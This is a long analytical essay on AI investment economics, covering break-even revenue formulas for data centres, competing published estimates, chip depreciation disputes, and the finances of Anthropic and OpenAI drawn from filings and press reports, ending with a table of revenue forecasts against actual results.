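Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on how legislators write it. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it mostly spares start-ups. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Their opposition is odd if they want regulation to keep out competitors. That motive would make more sense if the rule were a licence that only a few firms could afford, and such a proposal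 would deserve Ahmed's suspicion even if its backers were sincerely afraid.

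## How much would AI have to earn to repay the investment?

An investor can calculate how much AI must earn to repay the investment without knowing whether AI leaders are sincere about the income they promise. The calculation depends on four numbers: what the equipment costs, what return its owners require, how long it lasts, and how much of each dollar of sales is left after running costs. People disagree mostly about the last two. Published estimates range from $180 billion a year to $6 trillion, in large part because people are measuring different things.

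### The break-even formula

Suppose investors spend K on data centres today, and the equipment then brings in the same amount of cash, C, at the end of every year for L years. If they require a yearly return of r, all that cash is worth this much today:

C/(1 + r) + C/(1 + r)² + … + C/(1 + r)^L

Multiply the sum by (1 + r), subtract the original, and everything cancels except C at one end and C/(1 + r)^L at the other. The sum is therefore C × [1 − (1 + r)^−L] / r. Investors break even when this equals K, so the cash they need each year is

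C = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

Banks use the same formula to set mortgage payments. Cash is only part of revenue, however. Let m be the cash margin, the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs but before depreciation. Yearly revenue must then be

R = K × [r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)] / m

Goldman Sachs expects worldwide AI investment of around $1 trillion in 2026, so K = $1 trillion is roughly one year's investment. If investors require a 10% return and the equipment lasts five years, it has to produce $264 billion of cash a year. In the first year, $100 billion of this is the investors' return and $164 billion repays their investment. At a margin of 60%, the owners need $440 billion of revenue a year to have $264 billion left over. They need about $670 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years, and $271 billion if it lasts ten.

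| Cash margin | Lasts 3 years | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1,005 billion | $659 billion | $407 billion |
| 50% | $804 billion | $528 billion | $325 billion |
| 60% | $670 billion | $440 billion | $271 billion |
| 70% | $574 billion | $377 billion | $232 billion |

The required revenue is high mainly because the equipment has to be replaced so soon. If it lasts five years and the margin is 60%, AI would have to bring in $333 billion a year for investors just to recover their money, and $497 billion a year for them to earn a 15% return.

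The parts of a data centre wear out at different rates. Computing equipment is about 68% of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus. Owners usually depreciate buildings over about 20 years and power equipment over 25 or more, according to *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs study by Lee and Greenbaum (2026) of what the build-out will cost. Using those lives for the building and power equipment, and five years for the chips, lowers the $440 billion to about $361 billion. The lives assumed for the building and power equipment may be slightly too long, because Lee and Greenbaum also report that some AI data centres designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling that the next chips need.

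Idle capacity reduces returns more than the formula first suggests. In the five-year example, running costs are $176 billion a year. If customers use only 80% of the capacity, revenue drops to $352 billion. If half of the running costs are fixed, they fall only to $158 billion. That leaves about $193 billion a year, or $967 billion over five years, which is less than the equipment cost, so the 10% return becomes a small loss.

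Delays also raise the revenue needed, because chips age while the site waits for electricity. If the owners pay for everything a year before the site opens, and the delay uses up one of the chips' five useful years, the annual revenue they need rises from $440 billion to $578 billion. Falling prices also mean that more revenue has to come early. If revenue shrinks by 20% a year and the margin holds, the owners need about $628 billion in the first year, because revenue will fall to $257 billion by the fifth.

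These figures are all for a single year's investment. If the world spends $1 trillion every year on equipment that lasts five years, five years' worth of equipment will eventually be running at once, and the revenue needed will be five times $440 billion, or $2.2 trillion a year.

### Why the published estimates differ

The best-known estimate comes from David Cahn, then a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. His June 2024 article for the firm, *AI's $600B Question*, doubled NVIDIA's expected annual revenue, because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. It then doubled the result so that whoever uses the chips could keep a 50% gross margin. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) uses the same method and reaches $1.5 trillion. Doubling the hyperscalers' expected $750 billion of data-centre spending for 2026 gives the same number.

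Cahn's $1.5 trillion is all the revenue that one year's equipment must earn over its life, though readers often take it for a yearly figure. Spread over five years, it is $300 billion a year. Cahn also includes no return for investors while they wait to be repaid. If the half of revenue that repays the data centre must also yield 10% a year, the total rises to about $2 trillion.

Bain, a consultancy that advises technology companies and their investors, estimated the revenue needed per year. Its *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) started from $500 billion of yearly capital spending by 2030. It used the ratio of capital spending to revenue that cloud companies can sustain, about one to four, to calculate that this spending would require $2 trillion in yearly revenue. Bain thought that companies could find $1.2 trillion of it by moving their own computing to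 the cloud and reinvesting what AI saved them, which left a gap of $800 billion.

A year later Bain tripled its estimate of the revenue required. It now expects spending of up to $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, according to *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (The National, 2026). At the same ratio of four dollars of revenue to one of spending, that requires $6 trillion. Uses that Bain can identify today would bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, according to *You Won’t Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In* (McGeever, 2026). At least $4.2 trillion would have to come from robotics, autonomous systems and other products that barely exist.

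The $6 trillion figure depends almost entirely on the one-to-four ratio. If spending is steady, equipment lasts five years and the return is 10%, that ratio corresponds to a cash margin of about 33%. At a 60% margin, the $6 trillion would shrink to $3.3 trillion. The ratio comes from ordinary cloud computing, and applying it to AI computing means guessing that the costs will be the same.

JPMorgan's figure from November 2025 looks much less demanding. The bank calculated that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity", according to Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. That is about $35 a month from every iPhone user. J.P. Morgan Asset Management later described the same $650 billion as the revenue needed for a 10% return on "current" investments, which makes the hurdle sound higher than it is because the original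 figure covers investment through 2030.

It is hard to see how $650 billion a year could be enough. JPMorgan estimated AI spending through 2030 at $5.1 trillion before raising the figure to $5.5 trillion, as Fortune (2026) reported. Ten per cent of $5.1 trillion is $510 billion, which leaves $140 billion a year for electricity, staff and all replacement chips. With chips that last five years and a 60% margin, the formula gives about $1.8 trillion. The bank may count replacements somewhere else, but if it doesn't, it has assumed that chips never wear out.

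Lee and Greenbaum estimate only K. In their model, spending rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031 and totals $7.6 trillion over the six years. They start from Wall Street's forecasts of NVIDIA's sales, assume that NVIDIA receives 75% of all spending on computing equipment, and add the buildings and electricity those chips would need. So the model can't be evidence that the demand exists, and they don't present it as a forecast. It is more useful for showing what changes the total. The life of a chip matters most, since it determines how often owners buy another. Building costs have also risen, from about $10 million per megawatt for an older cloud data centre to $15–20 million for many new AI ones.

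Van Nieuwerburgh's newer estimate is the easiest to check. His October model, described in EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026), covers nearly $9 trillion of American investment from 2025 to 2032. He assumes a 10% return, a 50% margin and equipment that lasts six years, and calculates that the investment would need $3.55 trillion in annual revenue once everything is running. The formula gives about $3.5 trillion using the same numbers, with longer lives for buildings and power. A margin of one-third raises his answer to $5.38 trillion, and a three-year equipment life raises it to $5.7 trillion. Even the central figure is more than a tenth of today's US GDP, although some customers would be abroad and the economy will have grown by then.

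Two other estimates show the range. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, calculated in early 2026 that $431 billion of spending needed only $180 billion of revenue a year, assuming a 60% margin, assets that last five years and a 5% cost of borrowing. Shareholders usually want a much higher return than 5% for this much risk. The research firm Gartner concluded in October that data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue in total through 2030 and will get at most $3.6 trillion, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026).

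| Estimate | Date | Revenue needed | Spending it would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | June 2024 | $600 billion over the equipment's life | One year, at the 2024 rate |
| Bain | September 2025 | $2 trillion a year by 2030 | $500 billion a year |
| JPMorgan, via Tom's Hardware | November 2025 | $650 billion a year for ever | About $5 trillion through 2030 |
| Tunguz | Early 2026 | $180 billion a year for five years | $431 billion |
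| Cahn | July 2026 | $1.5 trillion over the equipment's life | About $750 billion |
| Bain, via The National | September 2026 | $6 trillion a year by 2031 | Up to $1.5 trillion a year |
| Gartner, via Hong | October 2026 | $8.5 trillion in total through 2030 | Data centres through 2030 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, via EconoTimes | October 2026 | $3.55 trillion a year at maturity | Nearly $9 trillion, US only |

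The estimates also differ in whose revenue they count. Cahn tries to count what the final customer pays. When a customer pays a lab a dollar and the lab pays 55 cents to a hyperscaler, as Anthropic did in early 2026, only the 55 cents can repay the data centre. If all the computing went through labs on those terms, customers would have to spend $800 billion for the hyperscalers to receive $440 billion. Some of the return never appears as AI revenue, for instance when Meta uses its chips to choose better advertisements.

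Nearly everyone who publishes these figures has some interest in the answer. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the financial data firm PitchBook, reports that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were in early talks to help sell Anthropic's shares. Sequoia backs start-ups that buy computing, and Cahn wrote in 2024 that overbuilding would hurt investors but help founders by making chips cheaper to rent. Consultancies sell advice to worried executives. Still, the assumptions behind a figure are a better guide to its reliability than the publisher's motives, since anyone can change the margin in a formula and see how the result changes.

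The revenue figures in these comparisons quickly went out of date. In June 2024 Cahn put the revenue of OpenAI, then far ahead of every other AI start-up, at $3.4 billion a year. In July 2026 Cahn cited a rumoured annual rate of $60 billion for Anthropic, about 18 times as much, while the revenue needed to repay the investment had grown two and a half times. As Futurism's *Cloud Burn* reported, the investor Harris Kupperman estimated in 2025 that data centres built that year would lose $40 billion of value annually and bring in $15–20 billion. A gap between one year's revenue and that year's building costs can close quickly if revenue grows as fast as Cahn's figures suggest, but it can also reopen, because the builders respond to growth by building more.

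### How long does an AI chip stay useful?

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, publicly accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by depreciating chips too slowly. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He argued that a schedule of five or six years is too long because new chips come out every year or so. Burry had also disclosed a bet against NVIDIA's shares.

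A company that buys $500 billion of equipment and spreads the cost over six years reports $83 billion of depreciation a year. Over three years it would report $167 billion a year, and its yearly pre-tax profit would be lower by the difference. The schedule changes neither the cash spent nor the total depreciation over the equipment's life, but while spending keeps growing, a longer schedule makes each year's profit look better. Lee and Greenbaum give the example of a $50,000 chip on a five-year schedule. If a better chip makes it uneconomic after three years, the owner has to record the remaining $20,000 as a loss then.

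Companies did lengthen their depreciation schedules before and during the boom. Microsoft extended its schedule for servers from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. In January 2025, Meta lengthened the period for most of its servers from five years to five and a half, while Amazon shortened it from six years to five for some of its equipment, citing the pace of AI development. Since two well-informed buyers of similar machines disagreed, it is hard to call either figure obviously dishonest. The companies also disclose the schedules in their annual reports, so an investor who thinks the equipment will last only three years can recalculate the profits.

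NVIDIA replied to Burry that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that A100 chips, introduced in 2020, were still busy. Burry answered, correctly, that a chip can be busy without being profitable. Suppose a chip costs 40 cents an hour to run and rents for $1. Its owner will keep it running even if it needed to earn $2 an hour to repay its purchase price. Rental prices are therefore much better evidence of profitability than use is.

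In 2026 those prices favoured the companies. Lee and Greenbaum found that A100s and the newer H100s still rented for enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. Owners can move an old chip from training the latest models to less demanding work, such as answering routine questions. Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* warned in late 2025 that chips risked becoming economically obsolete within two or three years, which has already proved too pessimistic for the A100.

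A contract from the same year shows how much labs will pay when computing is scarce. Rolfes reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 chips. That is up to $5,700 per chip per month, or $7.80 an hour, including electricity and the building. A new campus costs about $97,000 per chip, on Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. If SpaceX keeps 60% of the rent after running costs, it collects about $41,000 a year for each chip, slightly more than it would need to repay a new campus in three years at 10%. At that rent, the owner would still break even if Burry is right about how long chips last.

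The rent may not last. Either side can end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. Lee and Greenbaum acknowledge that high rents for old chips could result from today's extreme shortage, and chip shortages have ended before. Cloud firms charged as much as $8 an hour for an H100 in 2023, but by 2025 many charged between $2 and $3. Van Nieuwerburgh similarly notes that nobody knows what computing will cost once the data centres now under construction open.

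The A100 may also be a poor guide to the chips of 2026 because there are so few A100s. The five largest spenders are investing more than eight times as much this year as they did in 2020, so when this year's chips are old, companies will have to find less demanding work for many times more of them. A useful life of three years now looks too short for the chips that companies have already used. Six years is a reasonable guess for the new ones only if demand for cheap computing on older chips grows about as fast as the supply.

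### What a share price requires

Equipment that earns exactly the required return is worth what it cost, so a company valued above that cost must earn more than that return. If investors pay $2 trillion for shares in a company whose only asset is $1 trillion of five-year equipment, that equipment must produce twice the break-even cash. At the same margin, that means $880 billion of revenue a year instead of $440 billion. According to *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist* (Pringle, 2026), Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, warned in November that AI revenue can't keep paying for both infrastructure and shareholders' returns.

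Labs such as Anthropic rent most of their equipment, so their investors are paying almost entirely for future profits. Anthropic's investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026. Rolfes worked backwards from that price, using a 12% discount rate and 3% growth after 2030, and found that Anthropic would need $120–135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. The constant-growth formula for valuing a share gives a similar result. Dividing $135 billion by 0.12 − 0.03 gives $1.5 trillion, and discounting that over four years at 12% gives about $953 billion.

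Rolfes converted the required cash into revenue by assuming that a mature Anthropic would keep 30–35% of its sales as free cash flow, which requires a gross margin of 40–50%. Revenue would then have to reach $345–450 billion in 2030, which means growing 62–73% a year for four years from a base of $50 billion. Anthropic had recently grown much faster than that, but no software company has sustained such growth at this size.

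| Rolfes's scenario | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Fair value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Under 35% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| What the price assumed | 40–50% | $345–450 billion | $965 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

Rolfes therefore thought the shares somewhat expensive even in the base case. The S-1 has since supported the margin used in the calculation, because compute costs of 55% of revenue imply a gross margin of about 45% by Rolfes's method. No filing can yet confirm the revenue forecast for 2030. In the bear case, people who bought at a valuation of $965 billion would lose at least 70% of their money, even though $150 billion of sales would make the company one of the great successes in business history.

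By August some of Anthropic's backers expected it to list at $2 trillion or more. On Rolfes's assumptions, Anthropic would need $715–930 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify that price. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, got a much lower figure, $59–79 billion of yearly profit, by dividing $2 trillion by the multiples of profit at which large technology companies trade, 34 times the past year's and 25 times the next year's. The two results differ partly because Gerut's test requires the profits now, while Rolfes's investors wait until 2030 and want a 12% return for each year. The multiples also reflect expected growth. If technology shares in general are too expensive, a lab priced at the same multiples will be too.

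## What do the AI companies' own accounts show?

Both of those valuations rest on profits that Anthropic has not yet earned. Until recently, outsiders had to piece together its finances from leaks and press releases. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, a document for which it is legally liable, and it amended the filing three times in November. The S-1 gives the company's sales, costs and commitments. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, so outsiders know about its accounts only through leaked documents and people who have seen the accounts.

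### Anthropic's sales and costs

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about fourteen times the figure a year earlier. Kahn reports that about 80% of it came from businesses that pay by usage. Revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter and more than doubled in the second, according to *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, taken from the first amendment. The $16.8 billion that circulated in October was preliminary. Quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, a rate that would still more than quadruple quarterly sales if it lasted a year.

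Running the models for these customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Kahn puts computing and infrastructure for the research and development of future models at another $9.7 billion. Together these equal 74% of revenue, while Zinner, using the same filing, puts all compute and infrastructure at 55%. The gap may arise because the $9.7 billion includes other research costs, such as salaries. Either way, Anthropic spends far more on developing models than on running them for customers.

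Anthropic could not become hugely profitable for long by stopping its research, because customers would soon leave for a rival's better model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, attributes the slower third quarter to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's in quality. Anthropic also lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to price cuts and discounts. Research is therefore closer to a running cost than to a one-off investment, and accounting rules mostly treat it that way. A lab records research compute as an expense in the period when it uses the compute, while a hyperscaler spreads the price of a chip over five or six years.

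After all these costs, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blames the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute that it rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. If the same compute had cost a third less under long contracts, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.1 billion that quarter. When compute is scarce, a lab can therefore lose money because it has more customers than its long contracts can serve.

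### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, more than a hundred times its operating loss. Almost all of the net loss came from changes in the value of what the company owes to its investors. The operating result, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, excludes those changes, as well as interest and tax.

Anthropic had raised money by selling convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion and can exchange the loan for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises to $900 billion, the note is worth about $9 billion. A company that records its notes at market value then has to report a loss of $8 billion. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears without the company paying the $9 billion in cash. The loss is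 real for the other owners, who have given up $9 billion of shares for $1 billion. But it is largest when investors are most enthusiastic about the company, so it is a poor sign of trouble in the business.

When Anthropic's value rises, Amazon records a gain on its Anthropic shares and looks more profitable, while Anthropic looks less profitable. Neither change comes from customer payments. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, points to a $12.3 billion increase that Amazon reported in a single quarter, mainly from those shares.

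Anthropic's third-quarter net loss was $23.3 billion, again mostly because of the notes. But Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half, and that it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised.

### What "adjusted" profit leaves out

Labs prefer to report an adjusted profit, which leaves out costs they consider unusual or that use no cash. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second. (The preliminary figure was 11%.) The third-quarter margin amounts to an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, compared with the operating loss of $567 million.

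The difference of about $3.1 billion consists of $2.0 billion for Anthropic's matching of its employees' donations to charity and about $1.1 billion of pay in shares. Neither uses cash, but pay in shares is a cost to existing shareholders, because each new share leaves them with a smaller part of the company. If Anthropic stopped handing out shares, it would have to pay its staff more in cash. Leaving out the donations is easier to justify, provided that they don't recur on this scale.

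Adjusted profit accounts for a lab's main costs, including research compute and expensive short-term rentals. The ordinary operating result is still the best of the three measures for judging the business. By that measure, Anthropic is close to breaking even while growing very fast, but it has not yet shown that it can make a steady profit.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to pay its compute suppliers far more than it currently earns. Published totals of these commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they count different contracts. AIStockWire, a small newsletter that tracks these deals, helps reconcile the totals in *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026).

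| Anthropic's commitments | What the total covers |
|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| At least $475 billion | All cloud computing from its major partners, as of the October filing |
| Up to $750 billion | The same, plus leases of computing chips |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire's count of signed compute contracts, without data-centre leases |
| $900.9 billion | All purchases and leases in the 10 November amendment, including recent ones |

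The largest total includes an estimated $451.2 billion for leases that had not begun by 30 September. Anthropic can end some of these leases, and others depend on the landlord getting permits or finance. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of the contracts in its own count as non-cancellable, though Anthropic can leave the three big cloud deals if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and doesn't fix the breach.

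As of June, Anthropic's customers had contracted to pay it about $10.8 billion in the future. Anthropic has promised cloud companies about 44 times that amount. To narrow the gap, it now offers discounts to customers who sign contracts for several years with a fixed minimum.

A supermarket is in a similar position when it signs a twenty-year lease, since its shoppers promise nothing. The supermarket can do this safely because it can predict its sales quite well, but Anthropic cannot. Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's customers tend to stay. By the company's own measure, those who were paying a year ago now spend about nine times as much. But the product improved enormously during that year, so the increase is weak evidence of what customers would do in a recession or after a rival cut its prices.

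Amodei said in December 2025 that a lab has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. If the lab orders too little, it loses customers, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Anthropic has since signed or amended a large part of its commitments, and outsiders cannot check what it now regards as the 10th percentile.

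### If revenue grows at half the planned rate

The dates of the payments matter more than their total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports from the amended filing that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. If the payments after the first year are spread evenly within each period, they come to about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030 and about $30 billion a year after that.

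Suppose Anthropic plans for revenue to grow by 60% a year. Its third-quarter sales amount to $68 billion a year, so after four years it would have $444 billion, close to the top of the range that Rolfes thought its $965 billion valuation assumed. Suppose also that salaries and all other cash costs take 30 cents of each dollar. The cash left each year is then

cash = 0.7 × revenue − payments due

| Year to September | Payments due | Cash at 60% growth | Cash at 30% growth | Cash with no growth |
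|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $71 billion | +$5 billion | −$9 billion | −$23 billion |
| 2028 | $117 billion | +$4 billion | −$37 billion | −$70 billion |
| 2029 | $117 billion | +$77 billion | −$13 billion | −$70 billion |
| 2030 | $117 billion | +$194 billion | +$18 billion | −$70 billion |

If Anthropic grew at half its planned rate, it would use up $59 billion in three years and then start to earn money again. It could cover this with the $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The share sale it proposed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) would raise another $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees. Without the sale, Anthropic would run out of funds by 2030 if it grew about 15% a year, or in 2029 if it didn't grow at all.

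Some of the example's assumptions favor Anthropic. A price war would reduce revenue without reducing the work, and a company that expected 60% growth would already have hired for that growth. If the other costs took 40 cents of each dollar of revenue, the shortfall at 30% growth would be about $95 billion, which Anthropic could still cover.

Anthropic's shareholders would do much worse than its suppliers. Its revenue in the fourth year would be $194 billion instead of $444 billion. That is within Rolfes's bear case, so Anthropic could survive a shortfall that cost its recent investors most of their money.

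### What Anthropic tells investors about the future

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", which means using AI to do AI research so that each model helps build the next. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In the first amendment, it added that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. Meeting that definition would trigger further precautions.

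In these statements, the companies promise faster progress rather than higher profits. Automated research might cut the cost of each improvement, but it might also raise total spending on compute, since a lab with thousands of AI researchers would want to run more experiments. If all the labs automate their research at about the same time, customers could get most of the benefit through better and cheaper models. Anthropic argues that it needs automated research to keep up, but meeting that need might not make its owners rich.

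Anthropic makes a more modest promise about its compute costs. It expects its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, to replace the expensive short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity. Investors will be able to check within a few quarters whether it has.

Anthropic says in its risk factors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to decline. Both can be true, because growth can fall well below 47% a quarter and still be rapid. The company also warns that it may have to lower its prices. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will pay no dividends, so for now buyers can make money only if the share price rises. They will also have little say in how the company is run, because a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the directors.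 As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit it was set up to serve.

Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic, to sound like a normal company, discusses the danger of extinction only briefly in its S-1 and plays down what it would sacrifice for safety. This counts against the idea that warnings about extinction attract investors.

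### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its 2025 costs were $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft. Ed Zitron published these figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, and the Financial Times verified them. As at Anthropic, most of the gap between OpenAI's operating loss and its much larger net loss probably came from revaluing what it owed its investors.

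| | Revenue | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | −$20.92 billion | −$60.4 billion |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | About −$13.5 billion | Not reported |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.28 billion | −$0.69 billion | −$80.7 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion | −$23.3 billion |

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second. That figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Including it brings the operating loss to the $13.5 billion in the table. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.35 for every dollar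 of revenue, while Anthropic spent $1.03.

OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from −150% to −109% between the two quarters, but revenue grew by $3.3 billion while adjusted costs grew by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of sales. If that ratio held, the margin could keep improving but would never become positive. To break even, OpenAI has to add revenue faster than it adds costs. One quarter's change doesn't establish a trend, though, and OpenAI may be paying now for research and capacity that it will use later.

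The two labs also count revenue differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 in revenue and $20 in costs, while OpenAI, for some such sales, records only $80 in revenue. The profit is the same, but Anthropic's revenue looks larger and its profit margin looks smaller. OpenAI's sales are therefore somewhat closer to Anthropic's than they appear in the table.

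This difference contributed to investors' alarm in October. They had heard that OpenAI's run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year, was about $70 billion, and then learned that it was about $50 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that people took the gap as an admission that AI companies' finances were weaker than their leaders had claimed. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, relays a less alarming explanation from the Financial Times, which is that investors had scaled OpenAI's figure up to make it comparable with Anthropic's. Even the $50 billion figure should be treated cautiously, because it implies about $4.2 billion a month, while the monthly average for the quarter was $3.3 billion.

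### What OpenAI has promised to spend

In February 2026, a few months after Altman defended commitments of $1.4 trillion, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. By July the figure was higher. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports $750 billion, and *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a company presentation that gives $856 billion. Stan points out that the $856 billion also covers infrastructure, so part of the increase may be a change of definition.

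These are plans rather than signed contracts. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of contracts that OpenAI has signed, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Investors can't tell from public documents whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of that total, so they know much less about OpenAI's fixed costs than about Anthropic's.

In the July presentation OpenAI forecast that revenue would grow 77% a year, from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. From 2026 to 2030 it expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in. If revenue grew at half that rate, it would reach only about $132 billion in 2030, and total revenue from 2027 to 2030 would be about $380 billion less than planned. If OpenAI could not cut its costs, the cash shortfall would rise to more than $650 billion. It could save some money by training and running fewer models, but how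 much depends on those undisclosed contract terms. Anthropic could cover a similar setback from its own funds, while OpenAI would need new investors after missing its forecast.

OpenAI has begun the process of going public, which would require it to disclose more. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had submitted a draft filing to the SEC, which the public cannot read. OpenAI had not published an S-1 registration statement by mid-November, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, expected the listing in 2027.

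### Companies with other income

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, before the merger, xAI lost $1.46 billion on revenue of $107 million, according to Bloomberg. SpaceX now earns much more AI income from renting its data centres to Anthropic, under a contract that brings in $15 billion a year. That income doesn't depend on anyone using Grok, and Anthropic can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

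The hyperscalers were profitable before the AI boom. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together earned more than $350 billion in their 2025 financial years, largely from advertising, ordinary cloud computing, software and online shopping. If AI disappointed, they would have to write off chips and buildings, and their shares would probably fall, but people would still use their older services. AI labs have no such business to fall back on. The hyperscalers' future AI sales are less secure, because OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in compute contracts that AIStockWire tracks, and one of the two has losses larger than its revenue.

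NVIDIA's net income in its latest quarter was $65.3 billion, more than four times the combined operating losses of OpenAI and Anthropic in their latest quarters. It once earned most of its money from graphics chips for video games, but data centres now provide 93% of its revenue. NVIDIA depends on AI spending as much as any lab does, and its profits could fall sharply if its customers stopped increasing their orders and began delaying them.

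## Have earlier promises about AI come true?

The case for spending so much on AI rests on forecasts, some of which are now old enough to check. OpenAI and Anthropic have usually met or exceeded the revenue forecasts they gave investors. But OpenAI has used up far more cash than it forecast, and most businesses in a large survey published in early 2026 reported no gain in productivity from AI.

### Revenue has mostly beaten the forecasts

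The table below shows the yearly revenue forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic gave investors from December 2022 onwards, as reported by journalists, for all years that have ended or are about to end. Selecting forecasts by this rule avoids favouring the best and worst predictions, which people remember more easily. If a company gave several scenarios, the table shows the base case where journalists reported one and the most optimistic case otherwise. All figures are in billions of dollars.

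| Forecast made | For 2023 | For 2024 | For 2025 | For 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2022 | 0.2 | 1 | | |
| OpenAI, September 2024 | | 3.7 | 11.6 | 25.6 |
| OpenAI, early 2025 | | | 12.7–13 | 29 |
| OpenAI, summer 2025 | | | 13 | |
| OpenAI, early 2026 | | | | 30 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | | | | 36 |
| OpenAI's actual revenue | about 1 | 3.7 | 13.07 | about 35 (expected) |
| Anthropic, early 2025 | | | 2.2 | |
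| Anthropic, summer 2025 | | | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | | | | 18 |
| Anthropic's actual revenue | | | 4.6 | 33.2 in nine months |

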